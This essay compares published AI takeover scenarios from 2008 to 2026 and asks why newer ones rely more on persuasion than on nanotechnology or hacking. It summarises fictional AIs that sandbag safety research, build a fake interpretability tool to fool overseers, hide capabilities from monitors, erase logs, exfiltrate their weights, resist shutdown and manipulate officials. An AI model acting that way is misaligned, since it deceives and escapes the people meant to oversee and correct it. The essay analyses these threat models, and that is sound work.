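# Why AI takeover stories since 2024 rely more on persuasion than on nanotechnology or hacking

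## Takeover stories before chat assistants: nanotechnology, protein labs and hacking

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence gains control that humans cannot reverse. People who worry about this mostly imagine a misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its developers intended, and often a superintelligence, which is far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of thinking. For about two decades they have also told stories about how a takeover might happen. These stories, offered as illustrations or forecasts, describe how an AI that starts on someone else's computer reaches a position from which nobody can remove it.

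In the best-known older stories, the AI takes over through futuristic technology or hacking. In several prominent stories from 2024 to 2026, it depends much more on persuading executives, officials and the public to trust it. Persuasion here means changing what people believe or do through communication, whether honest, selective or deceptive. No census of takeover stories is known to exist, so any claim that persuasion has become more common applies only to particular well-known stories, and some early stories and essays already centred on it.

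### What a takeover story has to explain

The general case for worrying about AI is that if a system is much more capable than people and wants something incompatible with what they want, it will probably get its way. This argument is abstract, so people who hear it tend to ask how exactly that would happen. Authors answer with a story that lays out one path from start to finish. Most want to show that at least one path exists, and don't claim that events will follow it.

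Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most influential writers on AI risk, told a detailed takeover story even though he thought such stories could mislead readers. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an academic volume on global catastrophes, he warned about the conjunction fallacy, in which people often find a more detailed story more believable even though each added detail makes it less probable.

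The hard part of any such story is explaining how an AI could act on the physical world. A program can compute and send messages, but it runs on machines that people own, supply with electricity and can unplug. Yudkowsky considered the objection that an AI poses no great threat because, however fast it thinks, it can act only as fast as the human hands it directs. He replied with a thought experiment in which human civilisation is stuck in a box and can touch the outside world only through mechanical arms that move at microns per second. Everyone inside would look for the quickest way to get faster arms, and he expected an AI to do the same. He called what it would look for "rapid infrastructure", meaning a way to act on the physical world at large scale and high speed.

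We can compare these stories by asking whom the AI persuades, what it gains by this, whether the takeover would fail without it, and what finally gives the AI physical control. A step matters to the extent that the takeover would fail if the author cut it. Its importance can differ from the space it gets, since an author may spend pages on a campaign of deception that the AI could have skipped, or half a sentence on an errand that everything else depends on.

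### The protein-lab route

Yudkowsky's answer to the physical problem was molecular nanotechnology, machines a few molecules across that build things, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms precisely. The best-known version, diamondoid nanotechnology, is a proposal for machines made of stiff, diamond-like carbon structures. No such machines exist. Yudkowsky relied on a 1992 analysis by the engineer Eric Drexler of molecular manipulators that would perform more than a million mechanical operations a second. Raw material would be no obstacle, because atoms are everywhere and identical, and the machines would multiply exponentially by copying themselves.

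The story uses biology to explain how the first one could be built. Proteins, the working parts of living cells, are chains that a cell assembles by following instructions in DNA. Each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Commercial laboratories make such molecules to order, so a designer who could predict folding well enough to invent new shapes could order working molecular parts by email, without owning a laboratory.

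In the 2008 chapter, the AI solves the protein folding problem and emails its designs to one or more online laboratories. It finds at least one person on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool with a cover story into receiving the parcels and mixing the contents. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that takes instructions from outside, which the AI uses to build successively better machines until it has full nanotechnology. Yudkowsky guessed that this would take about a week from the moment the AI cracks protein folding. He was imagining a mind running a million times faster than a human one, for which a subjective year passes every 31 seconds, so the week of waiting for couriers would feel like some 19,500 years.

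He acknowledged that this was speculative, writing that it was only what he happened to have thought of and that with 19,500 years to think he might come up with something better. To him, the important point was that an AI would chain small capabilities together, as an intruder combines several minor flaws to gain full control of a computer system, and would try another path if one was closed.

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky also thought that an AI with working nanotechnology would have little need for people. It could rearrange matter directly, so it would have no use for robot armies, blackmail or subtle economic pressure. He thought that imagining an AI as a human genius who makes money on the stock market or leads a political bloc failed to take the subject seriously enough. Such an AI makes for good drama, in his view, because it is frightening but can still be beaten.

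Five years later Yudkowsky told the story again in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013), a long question-and-answer essay about whether automation causes joblessness. Asked how poor people will fare when corporations own superintelligences, he answers that a superintelligence would look for the fastest route to real-world power rather than trade shares in a bank's basement. It would email its DNA sequences, get its proteins back and proceed through second- and third-stage nanotechnology to the diamondoid kind. He says he often uses this illustration. This version leaves out the hired or tricked human, and the AI gets back proteins "which it can mix together". Presumably a person would still have to receive the proteins, but Yudkowsky seems to have thought the story made its point without one.

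The best-known version, item 2 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, also has a person run an errand for the AI. Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone, in June 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared. In item 2, the AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to a firm that ships back proteins. It then "bribes/persuades" a person, who never suspects that an AGI is behind the request, to mix them in a beaker. The proteins form a first-stage factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and copy themselves out of elements in the air. The bacteria spread around the planet on high-altitude winds, hide in human bloodstreams and strike on a timer, killing everyone within the same second. Yudkowsky has them strike together so that no one gets a chance to respond to a visible attack.

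Yudkowsky called all this his "lower-bound model", meaning that a sufficiently powerful AI could do at least this much. A human thought of the plan, and it uses machines that Yudkowsky believed earlier analysis had shown to be physically attainable. A much better planner could use the same plan, and would probably have better ones too. He was claiming that losing to such an AI would be at least this bad, which readers can easily mistake for a prediction that diamondoid bacteria would be the cause of death.

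The nanotechnology scenario is meant as a minimum for what an AI could do, so a critic who says that a real AI would surely choose an easier method has conceded the argument. Showing that the machines could never work would seriously weaken it, and critics have challenged the engineering, as in the essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). Yudkowsky pointed out that one older objection had already faded. Critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, but he heard this less after AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Designing a factory out of proteins takes much more than predicting their shapes, though, so AlphaFold 2 supports one step of the scenario and is little evidence for the later ones.

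In this story, the AI persuades one stranger, who does an afternoon of manual work for it. Diamondoid machines then give it physical control. The takeover would fail if nobody did the mixing, but persuasion is only one way to get it done. Yudkowsky wrote "bribes/persuades" as if the choice hardly mattered, and in 2008 he had allowed for blackmail as well. The stranger holds no office and controls nothing that the AI could not find elsewhere. He does not have to trust an AI or agree with it, since he doesn't know that he is dealing with one. If he refuses, the AI can ask someone else.

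Manipulation has a larger place elsewhere in *AGI Ruin*. Item 3 lists several kinds of system that would be lethal if misaligned, including one that could hack enough machines to build something smarter than itself and one that could "treat humans as manipulable machinery" if it had some two-way channel to them. Yudkowsky later suggests that a much smarter system could probably get past humans just by producing outputs for them to look at. So he thought persuasion alone might suffice before chat assistants were everywhere, but he didn't tell a story about it. The list doesn't describe an AI winning over an official or what it would say to one. He does mention a language model arguing with the public at scale, but he uses the example of setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to improve public debate to illustrate something far too weak to stop a rival laboratory from building a dangerous AI. That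 remark concerns a weak system put to a benign use, so it doesn't contradict his view that a much smarter system might succeed through persuasion, but it fits with his focus on other methods.

### A takeover by hacking

The essayist Gwern's comic story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, also from 2022, is dense with references to machine-learning research. Its stated purpose is to help readers imagine a "hard takeoff", a jump from ordinary to overwhelming capability within something like days, that involves only known kinds of neural network and known effects of scale. Gwern spends much of the story on how the AI became so capable, which Yudkowsky skips over.

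A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a routine experiment with an AI system called HQU and goes out to the bars. Overnight, HQU becomes capable enough to model itself as an agent. Its training text includes old internet writing about an evil AI named Clippy, and it begins to suspect that it is Clippy. It also works out that seizing the computers that set its reward would earn more reward than any task it has been given. It copies itself out unnoticed through a badly written web form, using SQL injection, a standard attack that enters database commands into a box meant for ordinary text.

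Clippy considers hiding for years, which would improve its odds if nobody has spotted it. It can't be sure of that, so it moves fast. It exploits a flaw in a new cryptocurrency, cashes out several hundred million dollars and spends it on cloud computing. Cloud companies limit how much computing a new customer can rent without talking to a sales representative, so Clippy makes video calls with a synthetic face and small talk about bad webcams. Then it finds an unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, and quietly takes over about a billion devices.

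A passage at this point could sum up the older stories. Clippy could set itself up as an outsourcing firm and earn money legitimately, but it rejects the idea as too slow. The narrator compares working with humans to trying to upgrade horses with wheels and carts.

The Clippy story still contains far more persuasion than the protein-lab route. Copies of Clippy go on social media to attack the researchers who have begun to study the worm, and forge inflammatory posts so convincing that employers fire the supposed authors. They try to radicalise everyone they can reach, with an ideology tailored to each person, and release compromising material about people who succumb too slowly. To target presidents and others of that rank, Clippy trains an imitation of each person and tests messages on it until it finds one that will extract a password or talk the target into paranoia. It also raises another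 half a billion dollars by spear-phishing employees of a game company, which means sending them fraudulent messages tailored to each recipient. Spear-phishing is both persuasion and hacking, so the story does not fit a strict division between the two.

The takeover would probably succeed without this persuasion, though with more trouble. The rented computers, which Clippy gets partly by charming sales staff, multiply its computing power more than a hundredfold. The Linux flaw raises the multiple past ten thousand and requires no persuasion. The online campaign gives Clippy time, since it needs several days to train a much stronger successor and an early alarm might interrupt the training. But Gwern describes the control that the campaign gives as relatively weak, a matter of nudging. Only one opponent, a government AI named LevAIthan, understands the danger. It pleads with its overseers to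 press the big red button, but they decide to double-check. Clippy then hijacks drones and crashes them into LevAIthan's facility, under cover of a fake environmental terrorist attack. By Thursday people have grasped what is happening and shut down large parts of the internet, but this hurts the companies that obey the order more than it hurts Clippy.

Nobody in the story trusts Clippy. Its victims think they are talking to a customer, a colleague or an angry stranger. It has no reputation for good advice, nobody has given it a position, and for most of the week it is safe only while people don't know it exists.

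The drones provide physical control only temporarily. Once the successor model, Clippy2, comes online, people turn into "gray goo" within a couple of sentences. Gwern is careful about the chemistry. He rules out a single tiny machine that can take apart any molecule and substitutes an ecosystem of nanomachines loosely inspired by living cells. He also hints that missiles play a part, through a long list of things people are not supposed to do, such as leaving nuclear arsenals open to cyberattack. The story explains nearly every earlier step, down to the size of the file that leaves the building, but not how Clippy2 manufactures the first nanomachine. It still relies on nanotechnology to get from computers to the physical world, and gets there faster than Yudkowsky did.

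## Where persuasion enters the stories of 2024 to 2026

Clippy spends its week hiding from people who would switch it off if they knew what it was. In AI 2027, the most famous takeover story since then, the AI's owners know where it is running and keep using it even after some of their own researchers warn that it may be working against them.

That story is one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario about the arrival of superintelligence by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. 80,000 Hours reports in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President Vance.

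Yudkowsky offered the protein-lab route as a minimum for what an AI could do. Kokotajlo and his co-authors tried to predict what would happen, so their AI does roughly what they think a real one would do. That difference in purpose could by itself change which methods appear in a story.

### How the AI in *AI 2027* gains power

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses each generation of its AI to help build the next. By June 2027 the latest, Agent-3, also advises on how to allocate the company's resources and handle the government. Staff are sceptical at first, but they start to accept its advice as it builds up a record of good short-term decisions. This is deference, which means following an AI's advice because it has proved competent, and it can happen without the AI trying to persuade anyone. Agent-3 isn't plotting anything, but its sycophancy, or tendency to tell users what they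 want to hear, makes it less useful for decisions whose effects are hard to judge.

Agent-4, which arrives in September, wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it plots to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain. It doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility as long as it looks trustworthy.

Agent-4 is then more or less caught when Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of it makes them better at some safety research, as though they had been trying to do it badly. Worried researchers write a memo, a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

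The two endings branch at this vote. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 until their lies contradict each other, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The most important decision in the plot comes before the AI has done much persuading. Agent-4 has hidden what it could, but humans argue for carrying on because the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

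Persuasion becomes central with Agent-5, which Agent-4 designs to gather power on its behalf. Agent-5 learns OpenBrain's internal politics from the company's emails and chat messages. It makes sure that the committee never sees evidence that would make it stop, and quickly supplies polished versions of whatever would make it trust Agent-5 more. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a fake tool for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is thinking from its internal workings. Agent-5 builds the tool to give accurate results in every test case but falsely report that the model's thoughts are harmless.

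In AI 2027, Agent-5 offers the committee things it wants, including profitable products, smoother dealings with Washington and a decisive win over China. The jubilant committee grants Agent-5 more autonomy. The members are easy to persuade because they had already decided that things were probably fine. China, now desperate, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans favour negotiating. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while he is winning, and he nods.

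By December, Cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk directly to Agent-5 on video calls, where it appears with a charming synthetic face. Almost everyone with access does so for hours every day. Officials who refuse lose ground to rivals who use it. Agent-5 adjusts its advice to suit its own aims and trades favours, for instance by saying that a certain senator might support an official's agenda if they worked together. It might blackmail an especially stubborn official, but only when it is extremely sure of getting away with it.

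In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using its own AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises to counter them within months. Senior officers dislike taking humans out of the loop, but they speed up Agent-5's deployment throughout the armed forces and the arms industry anyway. The Chinese AIs are making the same argument in Beijing, and each country's build-up presumably helps make the warnings in the other country true.

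The arms race gives Agent-5 its physical power. Both countries create special economic zones where AIs plan the factories and direct human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace deal under which a new system, Consensus-1, will replace them. The humans believe it will serve both countries, but it serves the two misaligned AIs. Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into areas where people live, and in mid-2030 it releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors.

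Hacking plays a smaller part than one might expect, given that Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and is superhuman at breaking into computers. Chinese spies steal an earlier model, which intensifies the race, but humans carry out that theft. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in their notes that Agent-5 could feed its overseers fake code, but that the risk of detection would be too high. Humans can still read all the real code but can't understand it. Agent-5 also cares more about reliability than speed, because a few years' delay matters very little to it compared with the risk that people might permanently stop it. It can wait because people already know about it and have decided to keep it, whereas Clippy, which could be found out at any moment, rejected honest business as too slow.

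### The skill of an ordinary lobbyist

Some readers doubt that an AI could talk people into disaster. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected this and added a note headed "Superpersuasion". Superpersuasion is persuasive ability well beyond that of the best humans. It need not mean the power to convince anyone of anything, a stronger claim that the note explicitly avoids. Kokotajlo and colleagues aren't sure that even a superintelligence could type something that would make a typical person betray their country, so nothing like that happens in their story.

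In AI 2027, Agent-5 uses ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, and is very good at both. It can give better advice than anyone else, and give it faster. Its explanation of why people should trust it is plausible, and many important people already believe it. They also have other things to worry about, such as voters, jobs and China. According to a note in AI 2027, the scenario "would make sense as-written" even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, strategy and charm as a typical corporate lobbyist. The note adds that the scenario probably underestimates what superhuman persuasion could do.

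The plot depends on persuasion, even if the persuasion doesn't have to be exceptional. If the committee, the administration and the generals had all refused, Agent-5 would have remained a very clever program in a datacentre that people could still turn off. According to the scenario, it could plausibly attempt an open coup in December 2027, but it holds back because humans could probably still shut it down. Without further persuasion it would have to take that risk, and even then it would rely on access it had won by being persuasive and useful.

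The takeover in *AI 2027* depends far more on trust than on superpersuasion. It also depends on people who are hard to replace, unlike the stranger in the protein-lab route, because there is only one US military.

It is harder to say how much of this is persuasion and how much is deference. If Agent-5 were honest and wanted nothing for itself, officials would probably still talk to it for hours a day and accept most of its recommendations, because the advice was good. They might hand over nearly as much control. But the fake interpretability tool and the slanted advice are persuasion, since they are meant to change what people believe. They keep people from noticing that the adviser they depend on has plans of its own.

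The comparison with a lobbyist is also incomplete, because a typical lobbyist can't build a scientific instrument that passes every test but gives false results about one thing. Lobbyists also lose often, partly because other people hire lobbyists too. Agent-5 has to win over a committee, an administration and the armed forces within about a year, and its opponents are mostly exhausted safety researchers and people whom everyone else takes for conspiracy theorists. Someone could find each victory believable and still doubt that they would all happen, which is the problem with detailed stories that Yudkowsky warned about in 2008. Kokotajlo and his colleagues would probably not mind this objection much, as they say they aren't especially attached to this path and explored many other branches.

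The 2026 essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* asks the reader to imagine being a busy politician whose AI wants to turn them against a longtime human adviser. Its author has run several tabletop exercises based on *AI 2027* and thinks most players underestimate how persuasive the AIs would be.

The AI directly accuses the adviser of undermining the politician. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work lately. An AI has fabricated a think-tank report that criticizes his foreign policy advice. Constituents' emails, some real and some synthetic, demand action on the issue that the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI offers the weakest counterarguments it can find. The politician also remembers ignoring the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, after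 which the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

The essay argues that an AI's persuasion would depend on a record of being right, rather than on the salesman's pitch that many people picture. It would be in the politician's interest to believe the AI nearly all the time, so a false claim would look just like the many surprising claims that had turned out to be true. The AI could get people to believe slightly crazy things, though not that 1 + 1 = 3. The argument assumes that the AI is trying hard to deceive, that different AIs collude and that nobody has put any protections in place. The story stops well short of a takeover, but it illustrates one step that the plot of *AI 2027* needs many times.

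### Sable, and a story led by hacking

Yudkowsky co-wrote one of the newer stories, so we can see how much one author changed. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell it in the middle part of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that they present it only as an example.

The story is about an AI called Sable, built by a company called Galvanic. AI in Context adapted it into a 40-minute video, and its list of changes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes several of the story's main steps. Galvanic gives Sable a large set of mathematics problems and runs it for sixteen hours on 200,000 processors. Sable reasons mostly in long strings of numbers instead of English, and its thinking becomes so unfamiliar that a safeguard meant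 to raise the alarm doesn't go off. It also finds a way of thinking that will make Galvanic's next round of training strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unsolved problem, but decides not to because this would attract attention.

Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic. The company is preparing a smaller version of the model, and the copies overwrite it with the version Sable wants. Sable also builds a narrower, obedient AI that specialises in biomedicine. A global pandemic follows in several waves.

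Sable misleads its developers by hiding what it can do, as AIs do in nearly all takeover stories. But it gets through these steps by technical skill and a break-in, and nobody has to take its advice. Yudkowsky and Soares picked the setup because it was "plausible and easy to write". They explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they deliberately made its expansion slow and easy to follow. They considered it entirely plausible that Galvanic could just tell Sable to improve itself, and that it would then become superintelligent without the events of the intervening chapters. If so, the story could leave out any persuading Sable does as it expands and still end in disaster.

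*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* suggests that governments could require DNA-synthesis laboratories to check for dangerous orders, and that a great effort on cybersecurity could make it harder for an AI to hide on the internet. These are sensible precautions against the mail-order laboratory and the computer worm, the main devices of the older stories, but they would do little about an AI adviser whom a president trusts.

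The video also shows that a writer can update a takeover story without adding persuasion. AI in Context made Sable more like a current language model, so that it reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies. The key changes they list all concern how Sable thinks, learns and uses other versions of itself, and none gives it more influence over people.

### An AI that appeals to governments

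Persuasion and manipulation play a larger role in Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* than in *AI 2027*, as Veld notes. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published Veld's scenario in January 2026. It reuses the earlier scenario's characters but changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, and Agent-4 fights back when humans try to shut it down.

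Agent-4 handles much of OpenBrain's security, so when Chinese hackers next try to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the model, it lets them succeed. In China it forms an alliance with the leading Chinese AI, Deep-1. In the United States, the President orders Agent-4 and a rival company's AI, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment. Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its own logs, and it draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour. The results are ambiguous, but the President still has Agent-4 shut down.

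Deep-1 does better with Chinese experts, who come to suspect that the Americans shut Agent-4 down for refusing to support their ambitions. China still freezes its own copies as a precaution, but Agent-4 first gets its weights out to cryptocurrency farms and small cloud providers. It then leaks them across the internet and writes to political leaders in several dozen countries.

Agent-4's letter is clever because it requires little trust. Agent-4 concedes that the leaders shouldn't fully trust it, but argues that they should trust the United States even less, since the Americans want to dominate everyone else and will soon have the technology to do so. It says that a country running it can monitor what it does and shut it down at any time. For leaders who might be tempted, it mentions that it could be useful to them personally.

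More than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, turn down an American counter-offer and start using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks. Agent-4 secretly helps criminals and terrorists so that these governments will need more help with security, and it runs tens of thousands of fake accounts that stir up hostility toward the United States. As tensions rise, many countries let it control the targeting of drones and missiles. In countries that don't, it hacks into the military software it can reach.

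Even so, the AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, and much of that depends on whether they can turn humans against each other. After Iran attacks a datacentre, the Americans respond with restraint, partly because Elara-3, an honest AI, persuades them to negotiate. Agent-4 and its ally settle for a deal that gives them three-quarters of outer space and leaves Earth to humanity.

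The story is an awkward example of a takeover by persuasion, since no takeover happens. Agent-4 fails to talk its way out of being shut down and fails to start a world war. But its bargaining position depends largely on persuasion, because most of the weapons and computers it ends up with belong to governments that chose to let it in. It gets some of the rest by hacking.

### What the sample includes

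Other recent work shows how easily one could stretch the category. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, includes a narrative called *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, in which the AI relies on communication, social engineering and long-term planning. The site presents it as one of many possible routes, and a companion piece, *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, describes AIs that already hold important roles. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* ends with a human in charge, so it is a different kind of takeover. In the same group's next large scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this scenario a recommendation, and it isn't a takeover story.

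The table compares the older stories with the three longest of the newer ones.

| Story | Whom the AI persuades | What it gains | Would the takeover fail without this? | What gives it physical power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-lab route (2008–2022) | One stranger, though a bribe would also work | An afternoon of laboratory work | Only if nobody could be bribed or forced either | Nanotechnology |
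| Clippy (2022) | Sales staff, employees, the online public | Computing power, money, a few days' delay | Probably not | Drones for a moment, then nanomachines |
| *AI 2027*, race ending (2025) | OpenBrain's overseers, senior officials, generals | Autonomy, then factories and weapons | Probably, unless a risky coup worked | Robots, drones, biological weapons |
| Sable (2025) | Its developers, whom it misleads about its abilities | Freedom from scrutiny | Concealment matters, but winning people's trust probably doesn't | A pandemic, then a superintelligence's technology |
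| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) | Leaders of more than a dozen countries, the online public | Computing power, control of weapons | Its bargaining position would be much weaker, and it never takes over | Missiles, drones, biological weapons |

The table contains stories that people interested in AI risk have read and argued about, plus one derived directly from *AI 2027*. Choosing stories this way is reasonable for finding influential examples, but it's a poor way to measure a trend. Five rows are too few to establish what share of all takeover stories involve persuasion, and the table omits other well-known ones, such as Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (February 2025). None of the takeover stories in the table dates from after January 2026.

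The rows aren't independent either. Yudkowsky wrote or co-wrote two of the stories. Veld worked with the AI Futures Project, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped him choose what happens in his story. The two rows in which persuasion matters most therefore come from one small group, and the recent story from outside that group depends more on hacking and biology. It is fair to say that the most widely read recent scenario gives persuasion much more weight than the older classics did, but it is harder to say whether writers in general have changed their minds.

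### Four explanations and what they predict

One explanation is that writers wanted to avoid disputed physics. Critics kept asking whether diamondoid machines could work, so writers looked for a plot that didn't depend on the answer. If this is right, the shift in plots should follow the criticism of nanotechnology, regardless of what was happening with chatbots, and familiar technology such as robots, drones and germs should replace nanotechnology. The AI would mainly need to persuade the people who control that technology, but the explanation doesn't strictly require persuasion because an AI could also hack into a factory.

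Another possibility is that chat assistants made AI influence visible, because millions of people were talking to a machine that could charm, flatter and advise them. If so, persuasion should become more prominent in stories after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, perhaps with a lag while authors took it in. The AI should mostly win over ordinary users and the public, through conversation and attachment. This view predicts little about what replaces nanotechnology, and an author could easily keep the nanomachines and add a friendlier AI.

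A third view is that AI already advises companies and governments, so writers only have to extend what is already happening. If so, the change would come somewhat later, and persuasion would become more common in the stories as officials and executives come to rely on AI at work. The AI in the stories would persuade those same people, and it would use what their institutions control, such as armies, budgets and building permits, in place of nanotechnology.

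The shift could also be smaller than it looks, if people remember the older stories for their nanotechnology and the newer ones for their politics. In that case, we should find persuasion in early stories and hacking in late ones, with no clear break at any date. The people the AI persuades should vary from author to author without much of a pattern. We should also find nanotechnology in some recent stories, and in others an AI that kills people by equally technical means, such as an engineered disease.

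## The view that authors moved away from disputed physics

People argued for leaving nanotechnology out of takeover stories long before chat assistants existed. One such argument appeared in *For FAI* (2013), a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. ("FAI" is short for friendly AI, an older name for AI that shares human values.) The writer, who had some experience in materials science, had read many examples in which an AI "cracks protein folding" and soon controls matter. The writer said the way these examples skipped over the physics set off "every crackpot alarm I have".

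Without calling nanotechnology impossible, the writer thought it less likely than superhuman AI, which made it the kind of added detail that Yudkowsky himself had warned about. The AI didn't seem to need it either, since a machine only slightly more clever and motivated than a typical human leader could take control by manipulating people, rigging elections, making friends and killing its enemies. The writer was also nervous about showing the literature to colleagues, who might dismiss the whole subject as soft science fiction if they met the jump from smart computers to nanobots too early.

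Apart from the rigged elections, this is fairly close to the plot of *AI 2027*, which came out twelve years later. So perhaps writers moved away from nanotechnology because critics objected to it and it gave sceptics an easy reason to dismiss the stories.

The older stories probably hurt their authors' credibility somewhat. Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. He seems to have coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" in a 2021 tweet, and it did not appear in the scientific literature. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of people who worry about AI risk, called the idea "patently ridiculous" and used it as a reason to dismiss the risk.

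Not everyone accepted the advice in 2013. One commenter replied that an AI could hypothetically use ordinary politics, just as it could hypothetically paint the Moon yellow. Another had always read nanotechnology as one example of a dozen powerful technologies an AI might find, so it hardly mattered whether nanotechnology itself worked.

### Building with single atoms

In ordinary chemistry, molecules mix and collide at random, and the chemist picks conditions that favour the right reaction. Drexler proposed a machine that would hold each reactive molecule and press it into place, building an object from a plan a few atoms at a time. Researchers call this mechanosynthesis.

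The physicist Richard Jones objected in his book *Soft Machines* (2004) that intuitions from ordinary engineering fail at the nanoscale. Molecules at room temperature move constantly, and in water they also collide with their neighbours, so a tiny arm or gear would shake and bend. Living cells make use of this motion, which carries their floppy parts around until they meet and fit together. Jones seems to have thought that Drexler's machines were possible in principle but would be very difficult to develop. Drexler's designs try to get around the shaking by using very stiff parts in a vacuum, and diamond is of interest because it is so stiff.

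Another problem is that a tool can't grip an atom and then release it. The tool has to bond to the atom, press it against a surface until a second bond forms, and then pull away, which works only if the first bond breaks and the second holds. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who did more than almost anyone to pursue Drexler's programme, worked with colleagues on a tool for placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. In one of their simulations, a version with a germanium tip failed four times out of five and a silicon version failed every time, because pulling the pair back off the diamond took less energy than detaching the tool from the carbon. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time. The tools were also so reactive that two could fuse if they touched.

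Freitas and Merkle's group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. The only experimental team to join was led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, who had started out as a critic. From 2008 his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurry images. Without a clear image they couldn't tell whether a tool had placed anything, so they switched to silicon, which is much easier to work with. Asked in 2023 about the scenario in *AGI Ruin*, Moriarty said that we are "a long, long, loooong way" from it. A computational physicist who reviewed this history that year guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they could ever work. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that looked into the risks, found little consensus about whether the technology is feasible or when it might arrive.

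Yudkowsky's main reply is the lower-bound argument from *AGI Ruin*, that if diamond is the wrong material, a better designer will find the right one. He has also tried to explain why anything stronger than biology should be possible. He argues that flesh is weaker than diamond because a structure fails at its weakest joint. Strong covalent bonds run along a protein chain, but the forces that keep the chain folded, which he compares to static cling, are about a hundred times weaker. Evolution never fixed this because it can only make small changes that each help the organism, while an engineer can make several changes at once.

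The LessWrong writer bhauth answered Yudkowsky in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. Strong bonds don't guarantee a strong material, because large objects usually fail when cracks spread through them. When pulled, large diamonds aren't necessarily stronger than good wood of the same weight. Evolution has also produced very strong materials where strength was useful, such as spider silk.

bhauth has a more serious objection about how anyone would make the diamond. Adding carbon to diamond requires very reactive intermediate molecules, which form only under extreme conditions, and enzymes can't stabilise them. Bones contain calcium phosphate because its ingredients dissolve in water, where proteins can carry them around. If bhauth is right, the protein-lab route has a gap in the middle, between the first-stage factory that proteins build and the diamond machines that come later. One commenter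 who had expected enzymes to manage it came round to thinking that it would be very hard, though he could still imagine a few routes.

The argument about strength may be irrelevant, though, because a takeover requires something that can copy itself and make computers without human industry, not a material tougher than bone. Algae already copy themselves using sunlight, and Yudkowsky has suggested that an AI could repurpose them to make computers. Sceptics answer that bacteria are already the self-copying machines people fear, and they haven't overrun the planet. It also isn't obvious how anyone would get a computer chip out of bacteria.

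### What has become ordinary since then

The first step of the protein-lab route no longer sounds exotic. Specialised AI systems could already design new proteins, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models doing so in November 2026 with reasoning and code. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to bind to five targets. A laboratory tested 322 of them and 35 bound, with at least one success for each target. This success rate of 10.9% was below the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool, and GPT-6.2 still needed specialised models to fill in the sequences and choose the candidates. It did better at changing proteins that already worked. When it redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 of the 182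 new versions bound.

A protein that sticks to something is far simpler than a protein factory that takes instructions. People also had to make and test these designs, and nine in ten of the first batch failed. The week that Yudkowsky allowed in 2008 is too short for many rounds of making and testing.

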